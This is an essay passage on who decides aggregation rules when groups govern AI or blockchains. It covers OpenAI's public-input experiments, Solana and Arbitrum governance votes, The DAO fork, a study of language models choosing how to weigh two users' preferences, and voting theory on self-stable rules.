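OpenAI began with several smaller experiments. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes a June 2023 pilot in which OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project produced a ranked list of the US public's concerns about AI. Participants used a "wikisurvey", in which people can add items for others to vote on. The organizers hoped the list would inform tests of new models and decisions about releasing them, but it was up to OpenAI to decide what to do with it.

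OpenAI had also launched a grants programme that May for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. The funded teams chose their own participants and voting methods. Inclusive.AI, for example, compared weighted and quadratic voting. OODA Loop reports that the programme led to a Collective Alignment team, which would build a system for bringing public input into OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* then described pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for using much broader public input.

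The 2025 survey could influence a model's rules more directly. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked responses to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then asked one of its models to rank the same responses by following the Spec, and found that the model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. If that figure measures agreement on which of two responses is better, random rankings would match 50% of the time. But OpenAI had already trained this model on human preference data, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the Spec.

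The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught some points that the automated method missed, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach would be hard to use with many more participants.

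OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. The company said that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed. One reason not to simply follow the rankings was that a person judging a single political message might approve of it without considering the effect of a chatbot writing millions of them. But OpenAI used participants' views to justify the changes without asking them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, so they had no chance to correct mistakes.

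The public still had more influence here than it had over Claude in 2023, because OpenAI committed to changing a document it uses in training its products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI. For now, they work more like a consultation than a vote, because the company chooses which suggestions to accept.

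### Voting at more than one stage

By the time anyone votes on principles, a developer has already decided to build the model and chosen its training data. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose "collective control", in which the people a system affects have a say at each stage of its development. They match many of these decisions to kinds of voting that theorists already study:

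| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Whether to allow the use, and what tests the system must pass | Vote for a set of tests, then take the median of people's proposed pass marks |
| Training data | How much to take from each kind of source, and what to exclude | Combine people's preferred shares into one division |
| Labels | What to do when annotators disagree | Use a voting rule, or keep the full spread of answers |
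| Design | How to balance capability against energy use or ease of explanation | Choose among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles to train on | Vote for a set of principles |
| Release | Whether the system has met the agreed standards | Make an explicit collective decision |
| Use | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Apply rules agreed beforehand |

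Taking the median gives people no reason to exaggerate the pass mark they want, as with other options on a line. The choice of method matters more for a set of principles. If 60 people approve ten principles, 40 people approve a different ten, and the constitution has room for ten, choosing the most popular principles would give the first group all ten places. A proportional rule would give it six and the second group four. Group-aware consensus would score all twenty principles at zero. The proportional result seems fairest in a parliament, where members can then negotiate, but a constitution made this way might give a model contradictory instructions.

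Bachmann and colleagues also suggest testing finished systems against standards from voting theory. One standard, participation, requires that stating your preferences never gives you a worse result than staying silent. Because AI systems are too complex to guarantee this, the researchers propose measuring how often a system fails. They are more cautious about anonymity, which requires equal treatment, because a system that ignores everybody fully meets that standard.

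The proposal is a framework that has not been tested with real participants. It doesn't settle who counts as affected or how non-experts should vote on technical questions. Developers could also cite technical requirements to dismiss the public's views on a system's design, a risk the proposal acknowledges. The framework treats the developer separately from the people affected because the developer ultimately decides how the system works.

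Whether to build an AI model and whether to release it seem the best questions to put to a DAO vote. They come up rarely enough for people to study them, and a yes-or-no result leaves less for a developer to interpret. Neither of the public exercises let people vote on them.

### Who interprets the principles?

A vote on principles happens once, but a model then has to answer questions that no voter considered. A DAO couldn't vote on each answer, because Uniswap's formal vote lasts a week and a chatbot's users expect a reply in seconds. Bachmann and colleagues accept that complex votes are usually infeasible while a system is running, so people have to agree on general principles beforehand.

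General principles can conflict. The public constitution included one principle favoring balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation and another against expanding on conspiracy theories. These conflict when someone asks whether the moon landing was a hoax. The model's answer to that question was probably what most participants wanted, but it is less clear what they would have wanted for a disputed medical treatment. They approved the principles separately and never voted on which should take priority. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model and that, in practice, these would need much more human input.

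The training still resolves the conflict. In constitutional training, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, software repeatedly draws principles from the list, and a model revises or compares responses in light of them. The result therefore depends partly on how often each principle is drawn, which acts as a voting weight, and partly on how the model interprets words such as "balanced". The model learned what those words mean from data and feedback that the developer chose.

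OpenAI encountered the same problem with its own document. It gives the example of a rule that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readings of this rule could lead to different rankings, and the interpretation also varied with the model OpenAI used. During the internal review, staff could consult what the company had meant by the rule, which OpenAI calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation". If a DAO's members had written the rule, nobody at the company could know their intention so directly, and the members might never have shared one.

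A DAO could keep some control by having members review a random sample of a model's answers and vote on whether each answer followed the principles. This would show how the developer was interpreting common cases, but it would be much worse at finding rare but serious failures. If one answer in 100,000 broke a principle, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including such an answer.

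## Who decides the aggregation rule in practice?

A fairly small group usually decides the aggregation rule, and makes most of its decisions before anybody votes. Founders write the first rules and distribute the first tokens, and programmers turn the rules into software. Later, a few large holders may be able to decide close votes, and occasionally the users of a blockchain reject what its software has done. During three votes on the Solana blockchain in August 2026, people were working from different descriptions of how to count the votes.

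### Three votes on Solana

On Solana, the operators who vote by default with other people's stake are called validators. Stakers, who receive a share of newly issued SOL, the network's currency, can override their validator and vote for themselves. The three proposals were:

- **SGP-0001**, a constitution that sets the rules for later votes.
- **SGP-0002**, a faster cut in inflation. Solana was issuing new SOL at 3.82% a year in June, and that rate was falling by 15% a year. The proposal would double the pace to 30%, so that inflation reached its permanent floor of 1.5% in about 2029 instead of 2032.
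- **SGP-0003**, a new transaction fee in two parts, one of which the network would destroy.

Each needed two-thirds support (66.67%). The table uses the final tallies from The Defiant's *Solana Validators Approve Doubling Disinflation in First Governance Vote*. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| | Turnout | For | Against | Abstain | For, ignoring abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 51.96% | 85.97% | 2.06% | 11.97% | 97.7% |
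| Faster cut in inflation | 60.70% | 67.00% | 25.16% | 7.84% | 72.7% |
| New fee | 61.14% | 53.90% | 18.92% | 27.18% | 74.0% |

The inflation proposal drew 176.29 million SOL for, 66.19 million against and 20.63 million abstaining. It passes whether or not abstentions count toward the total, but with them included it had only about 0.9 million SOL more than it needed. The fee proposal failed at 53.90%, but with abstentions excluded it would have passed with a slightly higher share than the inflation proposal.

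### What an abstention means

When the voting system launched in July, Solana Compass, a news site that covers the network, reported that there was no quorum and that abstentions would not count in the two-thirds majority. The *Governance FAQ* on the official Solana Validator Governance website cites the proposed constitution and gives a different rule, under which one-third of all stake has to participate, abstentions included, and two-thirds of the participating stake has to vote in favour. In earlier Solana votes, abstentions counted towards a 33% quorum but not in the majority, according to an article carried by the crypto exchange MEXC.

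News reports of the result disagreed in the same way. The Defiant gave 72.7% as the figure to compare with the threshold, while Protos' *Kraken tips Solana’s razor-thin inflation vote* gave 67%.

Under the rule in the FAQ, abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because both count toward the quorum and the total but not toward the support. Some validators who abstained on the fee may have known this. Others may have meant to stay neutral, as the Cardano Foundation did over its own conference, and unintentionally helped defeat the proposal.

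One argument for the stricter rule is that supporters of the new fee held only about a third of all stake, which is a weak mandate for changing what every user pays. But somebody should make that argument before the vote, in a document that everyone is using.

The software did not decide whether the proposal passed either. It locks the three vote totals and leaves people to interpret them, according to Solana Governance's *Finalize Proposal*, the documentation for the last step of a vote. Even a proposal that clearly passes is only a mandate, because the new inflation schedule still needs a separate technical proposal. Solana Compass notes that developers also have to ship the change and validators have to activate it.

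### Kraken's late switch

Whether one company decided the inflation vote also depends on how abstentions are counted. Kraken, a crypto exchange, runs two Solana validators. The larger one, with 8.9 million SOL, first voted entirely against the proposal, then changed its vote in the closing hours to 90.34% for and 9.66% against. The smaller one, with 3.3 million SOL, stayed against.

If Kraken, the larger validator, had not switched, support would have been 63.9% with abstentions counted and 69.4% without them. Protos used the first figure and called Kraken "mathematically decisive", while The Defiant used the second and concluded that Kraken's reversal alone would not have changed the outcome. Both calculations are correct. Other votes also shifted late. Six hours before the close, support was 65.4% even without abstentions. Galaxy, another large validator, then moved most of its stake from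 abstaining to voting in favor, and about 90 more voters cast ballots in the final hour.

The opposition was concentrated too. Figment and Everstake, two companies that stake on behalf of customers, supplied just over half of the votes against. Like Solana Company, they earn money from staking, and the proposal projected that the first-year yield would fall from 4.93% to 4.34%.

None of these companies wrote the counting rule, but it gives them much of their influence. A holder who never thinks about governance still adds weight to a validator's vote. The override may not help an exchange's customers, because using it requires proving control of a stake account, and the exchange may control that account. If stake counted only when its holder voted, Kraken and Figment would have had to persuade their customers to vote.

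### Errors in the software

The voting website meanwhile displayed a third quorum, 60%, because a programmer had written that number into its code, as Solana Compass (2026) reported shortly before voting began. A contributor called 0xIchigo submitted a correction on 21 August, two days before the scheduled start. One of the inflation proposal's two authors uses the same name.

The mistake affected only the display, but if 60% had been the real quorum, the constitution would have failed for lack of turnout despite its 86% support, and the inflation proposal would have narrowly passed with 60.70%. A wrong number on the screen can also change how people vote. An opponent who believed it might have withheld their vote to keep turnout below 60%, but under the actual one-third quorum, not voting only made the proposal easier to pass. This worry is realistic because Helius, the Solana infrastructure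 company whose two employees wrote the inflation proposal, reported that voters had strategically withheld votes in an earlier contest over inflation, in 2025.

A more serious error could leave stakers' ballots out of the count. If a staker voted before their validator did, the program held the ballot until the validator voted, and if the validator never voted, the ballot could go uncounted. Asymmetric Research, a security firm, reported the error to the Solana Foundation on 10 July, and the fix went live on 3 August, three weeks before voting began, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* (2026).

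In the inflation vote, 212 stakers with 2.81 million SOL voted for themselves while their 102 validators cast no vote at all. Asymmetric estimated that under the old code, support would have been 66.65%, just short of the threshold. Nearly all of those stakers' SOL must have been in favour, because removing 2.81 million from both the supporters and the total gives the same figure:

(176.29 − 2.81) / (263.11 − 2.81) = 66.65%

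With abstentions ignored, the proposal would also have passed under the old code, with 72.4%. So the flaw could have reversed the result only if the stricter rule on abstentions also applied, and voters had chosen neither the flaw nor the rule.

Nobody would seriously defend discarding valid ballots, and the programmers repaired the code before anyone knew which side would benefit. The same repair would have been much harder to justify on the last day of voting. With the proposal at 66.65%, it would have turned defeat into victory, and opponents would have had good reason to ask who had authorized it.

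Whoever controls the text of a proposal has similar power. Solana freezes the wording before the discussion period, but not every blockchain does. In May 2022, after the Terra blockchain's currencies collapsed, their holders voted on a plan to start a new blockchain. The blockchain recorded their votes, but the plan was text on an ordinary website, and it changed after voting started. Menzel, of Figment, told Fortune (2022) that this was highly unusual: "After one person has voted, you should never be able to change the proposal." The early votes still counted, although they had been cast on a different plan.

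### Validators choose the electorate

Solana's voting system grew out of the work of a few people. In *Before the Constitution*, cfl0ws traces it to a gathering in Vienna in the summer of 2023 and recalls that most of the work took place on a chat server "with almost nobody watching". The validators who started it thought the network would eventually need a way to govern itself and didn't want to wait. Most rules probably begin this way, because somebody has to write a draft and the people who care enough to do it are rarely typical.

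According to Helius, more than 170 validators, together representing 14.3% of all stake, took part in an advisory vote in October 2023 on who should be able to vote in future. Over 70% of that stake, or roughly a tenth of the network's total, favoured letting only validators vote. The validators were deciding whether to share power with the people whose stake they were voting with. Under the 2026 rules, 14.3% would not be enough to call a vote, because validators with 15% of stake have to request one.

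The decision to exclude stakers lasted three years. During that time, it determined whose votes counted, including in the 2025 contest over inflation, and Helius found that validators could vote against the wishes of the people who had delegated to them. Chainflow, a validator that had argued for including stakers, writes in *How Staker Override Works on Solana, and Why You Should Use It* that stakers now have the final say over their own votes.

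The Solana Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, also affects the weights. Helius reports that its delegation programme had placed 41 million SOL, 10% of all stake, with 897 validators. Each validator could vote with the stake it received, so the Foundation's choice of validators partly determined how many votes each one had.

By 2026 the organizers were consulting more widely. The invitation to a *Solana Constitution and Declaration Consultation Event* lists quorum, discussion periods and voting thresholds among the matters the constitution would settle. The constitution then went to a vote under its own proposed quorum and threshold, which the website applied to all three proposals before anyone had adopted the draft.

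This hardly mattered for the constitution, because 86% support on 52% turnout passes under either account of the rules. It mattered more for the fee proposal, which failed because of a rule on abstentions that voters were still deciding whether to accept. If the organizers had held the constitution vote first and the other two a month later, supporters of the fee would have had much less reason to complain.

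### Arbitrum's founders ask for approval

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records them there. In March 2023, its founders introduced 10 billion ARB governance tokens. They allocated about 27% to the team and advisers, 17.5% to investors and 11.6% to users, with most of the rest going to a treasury. They therefore decided how many votes each group could have before anyone cast a ballot.

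In the first proposal, AIP-1, token holders voted on a constitution, a twelve-member Security Council and much else as one package. It included 750 million ARB, worth nearly $1 billion at the time, for the Arbitrum Foundation, which would run the DAO's affairs. During the vote, holders noticed that the Foundation had already moved some of the tokens. The Foundation disclosed that it had lent 40 million to a trading firm and exchanged another 10 million for cash.

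The Arbitrum Foundation said that AIP-1 was meant to ratify decisions it had already made. This infuriated people who thought they were being asked for permission, and about three-quarters of the votes were against the proposal.

The Foundation had a point that a DAO can't vote on its own creation. Somebody has to issue the tokens, deploy the contracts and pay the lawyers before there is an electorate, and the vote on AIP-1 depended on tokens and procedures that the founders had set up. But the Foundation could less easily justify calling a vote without making clear that a "no" would leave many of the decisions in place.

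After the rejection, the Foundation split the package into smaller proposals, accepted a four-year schedule for releasing its remaining 700 million ARB, and promised to report on its spending. Holders approved the revised proposals that April. So voters can get a founder's first draft changed, at least when the founder needs their goodwill. But the Foundation had still written the text they were bargaining over, and the founders had distributed the votes.

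The constitution they approved includes the rule for changing it. An amendment needs more votes for than against, and to meet the quorum, votes for and abstentions together had to reach 5% of the tokens eligible to vote. Abstentions don't count against a proposal, so all three of Solana's proposals would have passed under this rule. In 2025, after turnout had made the quorum difficult to reach, holders used the amendment procedure to lower it to 4.5%, in a vote that still had to meet the 5% quorum.

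In an emergency, nine of the Security Council's twelve members can alter the software immediately, without putting the change to a vote. Token holders elect the council, but the founders picked its first members.

### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The best-known case of people overriding a DAO's code, and one of the oldest, involved The DAO, an investment fund that launched on Ethereum in April 2016. Its members would vote on which projects to finance. It raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of the code in ordinary language.

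A flaw in the code made the contract pay a withdrawing member before reducing the member's balance. In June, an attacker used a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another, so The DAO kept paying out against a balance it hadn't yet reduced. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether. The money went into an offshoot of The DAO, where the rules locked it for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

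An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the money was legitimately theirs because the code had allowed every step. The argument was plausible under The DAO's terms.

Ethereum's developers considered freezing the money, but dropped that plan when researchers found it would expose the network to attack. They then proposed a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's own rules that would move The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a new contract where members could reclaim it. The DAO's voting system could not authorize this change, which would happen if enough people ran the new software.

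To measure opinion, the developers used Carbonvote, a website where people voted with the ether in their accounts. About 87% of the ether used to vote was in favour of the fork. But people voted with only about 5.5% of all ether, and roughly a quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address. The vote had no quorum, and people had little notice of it. The developers of Geth, the most popular Ethereum program, still used the result to choose the program's default setting. Anyone could change it, but defaults have a large effect on people who haven't followed the debate.

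The fork took place on 20 July 2016, and most miners, who then did the work validators do now, followed it. A minority thought that reversing a contract's result betrayed the purpose of a blockchain. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the ether. Within days an exchange began trading the old chain's coins, which helped it survive.

Developers wrote the options, ether holders with large accounts dominated the poll, and miners and exchanges determined which versions were worth using, so it would be generous to say that "the community" decided. Still, everyone who held ether before the split had coins on both chains afterwards, so even the people who lost could carry on with whichever chain they preferred.

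That remedy would not work for a vote about advanced AI. Members who rejected the result could copy the DAO's software and start another DAO, but they would still have to live with the AI system and the outcome the aggregation rule had produced.

### Letting an AI model choose the rule

A DAO that used a language model to combine its members' views would add another possible decision-maker. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus do when two people want different things and nobody has specified how to weigh their preferences.

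Each problem had two users and five options, with a rating from each user for every option. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating. Another picks the option whose lower rating is highest, which avoids leaving either person very unhappy. In this example from the study, the first rule selects C and the second selects D:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
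| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Du used 1,000 problems with randomly generated ratings and 1,000 with real film ratings from the MovieLens database. In 600 of each kind, the two rules led to different options. Every model received each problem under three sets of instructions, for a total of 18,000 responses. In the first, Du only asked for a recommendation. In the second, Du told the model that the users would decide how to trade off their preferences, and that it should consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, Du authorized the model to choose an approach and asked it to explain the choice briefly.

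When the instructions didn't say who should choose, the models recommended one option in 93.3% to 97.9% of the problems where the rules disagreed. When users kept the choice for themselves, only one of 3,600 responses recommended an option. Almost all the others explained which option each rule led to and asked the user to choose. When users delegated the choice, the models always made it.

The models didn't all make this choice in the same way. The table shows how often each model recommended the option with the highest total rating in problems where the rules led to different options. Nearly all the other recommendations were for the option whose lower rating was highest.

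| | No instruction, random ratings | No instruction, film ratings | Delegated, random ratings | Delegated, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

In the example, when the choice was delegated to them, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, because the models found the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du named the rule.

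Each model also lacked a settled rule of its own. When the same problem was repeated, GPT's recommendation changed in 8.0% of cases, Qwen's in 10.0% and Claude's in 20.4%. Presenting the options as restaurants or travel plans changed the answer in 14% to 24% of cases, although some of that is the same run-to-run variation. Du therefore warns against reading the percentages as fixed policies. A recommendation that matches a rule also doesn't prove that the model applied it.

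The study differs greatly from a DAO. It had two users rather than millions, and they rated films on the same numerical scale, which avoids most of the difficulty of comparing people's preferences. The ratings also came from people who had never planned to watch anything together. A model that summarized thousands of written opinions would have many more ways to weigh them, and readers would find it harder to tell which one it had used.

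Encouragingly, the models almost always let users choose the aggregation rule when asked to, though they seldom raised the question unprompted. A DAO could require the same and publish the alternatives before anyone acted on a summary. Two users can then discuss the alternatives and choose between C and D, but several million members would need to vote on which approach to use, and somebody would have to decide how to count that vote.

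## Can the choice of rule itself be made legitimate?

Suppose 100 members of a DAO vote on how to count their votes. Sixty want a simple majority to be enough, and forty want to require two-thirds. If simple majority is already in force, a proposal to switch to two-thirds gets 40 votes and fails. If the two-thirds rule is in force, a proposal to switch to simple majority gets 60 votes, short of the 67 it needs, and also fails. The members want the same things in both cases, so whoever picked the starting rule determined the result.

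The members could first vote on how to choose between the two rules, but that vote would need a rule too, and so would any vote before it. Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000) credits the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock with first raising this regress, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

The regress does little harm when the competing rules give the same result. If 70 of 100 members preferred simple majority, it would win under either rule. Voters ratified Solana's constitution under its own proposed rules, but it had enough support that the dispute over abstentions didn't affect the outcome. The regress causes problems when support falls between the two thresholds. Suppose 51 members adopt the two-thirds rule by simple majority. If two of them change their minds the next day, 51 members will want to return to simple majority, but they will need 67 votes.

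### Who votes on who may vote?

In 1983, the political theorist Frederick Whelan described a similar difficulty, the boundary problem. A group can't use a vote to decide who belongs to it, because it would first have to know whose votes on membership to count. If a region wants to leave a country, most voters in the region may favour leaving while most voters in the whole country oppose it, and neither vote can settle which electorate was the right one.

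A popular answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who votes. He proposed including everyone any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

A DAO for all of humanity seems to meet that standard, but it would still have to decide whether and how to represent children. Suppose that in a population of 100, the 75 people aged 15 or over vote 40 to 35 for a policy with benefits now and burdens in thirty years. If guardians also voted on behalf of the 25 children, and cast 16 of those votes against the policy, it would lose by 51 to 49. Somebody has to decide whether the guardians' votes count, and if only the 75 decide, they are voting on whether to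 reduce their own power.

Future people would need guardians too. If those guardians had votes in proportion to the number of people who may ever live, they could outvote everyone alive today. If they had no votes, people alive today could leave all the harm from their decisions to future generations. Someone would have to choose any weight in between, so Baum's question of whose values count also raises the question of who is entitled to decide.

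Existing voters also have interests of their own. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, models a group that can widen or narrow its own franchise, from a single ruler to everybody. Voters benefit both from dividing existing resources and from making correct decisions, which more voters can help with. Stable electorates are smaller when resources matter more or when each voter judges well alone. If advanced AI produced great wealth to divide, a DAO's first members would therefore have a reason to keep others out. The model also allows several stable electorates of very different sizes, so the group's initial electorate may determine which one it reaches.

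### Unanimity at the founding

Buchanan and Tullock argued that everyone should agree to the rules, though they didn't expect unanimity on everyday decisions. In their account, requiring a larger share of votes reduces the harm that other people's decisions could do to each person, but makes agreement harder to reach. Each person weighs these effects, so people may unanimously accept a rule that lets others outvote them later. They are more likely to do so if they don't know which side of future disputes they will be on.

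A draft constitution for the European Union had a similar rule. According to Barbera and Jackson, it let national leaders switch a policy area from unanimous to qualified majority voting, but only if all of them agreed.

If all 100 DAO members agree to simple majority, none of them can complain that the others imposed it. But each of them could have refused. If each of the world's 5.8 billion adults had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 5,800 would refuse. Some might do so on principle, and others might hold out for payment.

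The veto protects people from a rule they don't want, but not from what happens without one. Developers would keep building AI while people argued about the rule for a vote on it, so anyone happy with that could refuse to sign without losing anything.

The founders could instead go ahead with whoever was willing to sign, as most associations do. That would give the DAO a good claim to govern its signatories, but no authority over the people who stayed out.

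### Choosing without knowing your side

Because people's interests can bias their choice of rule, another approach is to ask which rule they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing those interests. Around 1969, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor developed an argument of this kind for majority rule. It assumes that people want decisions to match their preferences as often as possible and have no reason to expect to be on one side more often than the other.

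With three members who each have an independent 50% chance of wanting any given change, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Chance that a member gets their way |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 75% |
| A permanent dictator, chosen by lot | 67% |
| Change needs all three votes | 62.5% |
| Change needs only one vote | 62.5% |

Under simple majority, a member loses only when both of the others disagree with them, so they win 75% of the time. If change needs all three votes, a member who opposes it always wins, but a member who wants it wins only when both of the others want it too. A member then wins ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 62.5% of the time.

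Barbera and Jackson explain why people who rarely want change wouldn't prefer a higher threshold if they were all equally likely to want it. Even if each member of a group of three has only a 1% chance of wanting a change, whenever exactly two want it, any given member has a two-in-three chance of being one of them. Requiring all three votes would therefore more often block a change that member wants than one they oppose.

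Simple majority also satisfies the most people in each vote, whatever the mix of voters. It therefore suits Harsanyi's version of the veil, in which a person has an equal chance of being anybody and wants the highest expected welfare. But this assumes that every win and loss matters equally. Suppose an unwanted change hurts each opponent *L* times as much as a blocked change hurts each supporter. The change then raises total welfare only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than *L* to one, which means that their share of the votes is above

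L / (L + 1)

Rawls's version doesn't let people rely on such averages, because they don't know the odds. If they chose the threshold to guard against the worst outcome, the answer would depend on which outcome they considered worst:

| What people assume behind the veil | Threshold for change |
|---|---|
| Wins and losses all matter equally | More than half |
| An unwanted change is twice as bad as a blocked one | More than two-thirds |
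| An unwanted change is nine times as bad | More than 90% |
| They must avoid the worst case, which is an unwanted change | Everyone |
| They must avoid the worst case, which is staying as they are | One person |

Rawls accepted a form of majority rule for making laws, within a constitution that protects basic liberties. The table shows how much a small change in the assumptions could affect the answer. People behind the veil would still have to estimate how dangerous AI is. Someone who fears releasing a powerful system too early would choose a much larger *L* than someone who fears delaying a cure for cancer.

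Nobody votes behind a veil of ignorance. Barbera and Jackson observe that even if a group had chosen its rule behind one, the rule would still have to survive once people knew their own positions.

### Rules that survive their own use

Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could win enough votes under it to replace it. In the opening example, simple majority and the two-thirds rule are both self-stable, as long as they are the only options.

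If everybody is equally likely to want change and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. The result changes when some people are more likely to want change than others. In one example, four cautious members each have a 1% chance of wanting a change, and six reformers each have a 99% chance. The cautious members want a threshold of eight votes, and the reformers want four. When exactly four people want a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has about a two-in-three chance of being one of them.

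| Votes needed | Who could change the rule? |
|---|---|
| 4 | The four cautious members, who want a higher threshold |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers, who want a lower one |
| 7 | Nobody, because neither group has seven votes |
| 8 | Nobody, because the reformers have only six votes |

So the reformers are a majority but can't keep the threshold they want, because a rule that needs only four votes lets four people replace it. Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In a group of five, three members may want a threshold of two votes, one may want three and one may want four. If the threshold is two, the two members who want a higher one can raise it to three, but then the three who want two can lower it again.

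A threshold is only one part of an aggregation rule. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example in which 19 people have to choose a counting method as well as an option:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

The Borda count elects A, the Condorcet winner is B, a runoff elects C and plurality elects D. Suppose people care only about the result, so they rank each method by the option it would elect. The four people in the first row, for example, like the Borda count best, followed by the runoff. Voting on the method then repeats the original disagreement, so a plurality vote picks plurality, a runoff picks the runoff, and so on.

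A stricter test, which Semih Koray calls self-selectivity, requires a method to win whenever voters use it to choose between itself and any set of rivals, whatever the voters' preferences. Most methods fail, including the Borda count. Suppose two of three voters rank five options A, B, C, D, E, and the third ranks them E, B, C, D, A. The Borda count gives each option four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to none for a last, so B beats A by 9 points to 8. Suppose the three then use the Borda count to decide whether to keep it or make the first voter dictator. The first voter would choose A, and two of the three prefer A to B, so those two prefer dictatorship. With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so dictatorship wins.

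Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that when there are three or more options, dictatorship is the only self-selective method that treats all options alike and elects any option that everybody ranks first. Dictatorship selects itself because a dictator always gets their favourite option and so has no reason to choose another method.

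The test may be too demanding. Koray and Slinko point out that it compares a method with rivals no society would consider. They therefore study a constitution that allows only efficient methods, which never pick an option when everybody prefers another. But under their conditions, the only methods that pass are dictatorship and one that picks the efficient option a particular voter likes least.

Gafni, writing with DAOs in mind, studies yes-or-no votes, including rules that give some voters more power than others. One result assumes that each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, and that voters with nothing to gain or lose from a new rule might vote for it anyway. Under these assumptions, dictatorship is the only rule safe from replacement among those where extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous vote always prevails.

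For example, suppose three members vote by simple majority, and each gets their way 75% of the time. Somebody proposes letting either member 1 or member 2 pass any proposal alone, with no say for member 3. Members 1 and 2 would still get their way 75% of the time, because they would always win when they wanted a change and half the time when they didn't. They might both vote yes, which is enough to pass it. Member 1 could then pass a proposal to become dictator.

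Members who thought ahead would refuse the first step, as would members who prefer to leave a rule alone when they have nothing to gain from changing it. Gafni finds that foresight lets some additional weighted voting rules survive in groups of four and five. The bleak result is better read as a warning about careless amendments than as a prediction that every DAO will become a dictatorship.

A rule's survival is also weak evidence that it is fair. Dictatorship survives easily, and Barbera and Jackson say they are not trying to show which constitutions are better.

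### Rules for changing the rules

Many organizations try to keep their rules stable by making them harder to amend than ordinary policies. A voting rule is fragile when changing it takes less support than the rule itself requires. For example, California required two-thirds support for certain school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. In 2000, they lowered it to 55% through a ballot measure that received 53.4% of the vote, which was below both thresholds.

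Barbera and Jackson proved that simple majority for ordinary decisions is always self-stable (no other threshold can win enough votes to replace it) if amendments need unanimity. No change can be unanimous because at least one voter doesn't want a higher threshold and at least one doesn't want a lower one. A two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always enough. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 members, or 69%, want a threshold below half, so they have enough votes to lower it.

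Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. People who control ordinary decisions also control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the stricter rule ineffective in practice. Gafni adds that separate amendment rules are uncommon in DAOs.

*Constitutional Consensus for Democratic Governance* (Keidar, Lewis-Pye and colleagues, 2025) describes an amendment procedure for digital communities that give each person one vote. The software runs on members' phones instead of relying on an outside blockchain. Members can amend three parts of the constitution: the list of members, the threshold and a technical time limit for messages.

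Members don't need to draft amendments to the threshold. Each member states the threshold they want, anywhere from 50% up to but not including 100%, and at regular intervals the software applies what Keidar and colleagues call the *h*-rule:

- It raises the threshold to the highest new value for which more than that share of all members asked for that value or higher.
- It lowers the threshold to the lowest new value that satisfies more than the *current* threshold's share of members, meaning that they asked for that value or lower.
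- If neither applies, the threshold stays the same.

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and 60 of 100 members ask for two-thirds while the other 40 ask for 50%. An ordinary majority vote would raise the threshold to two-thirds. The *h*-rule wouldn't, because 67 members would have to ask for it. If thresholds are whole percentages, the *h*-rule raises the threshold only to 59%, since 60 members asked for at least that much and 60 is more than 59% of 100. The same 60 members could later lower it. A group therefore can't impose a threshold that it is too small to meet, which solves the problem of the 51 members who brought in a rule and couldn't undo it.

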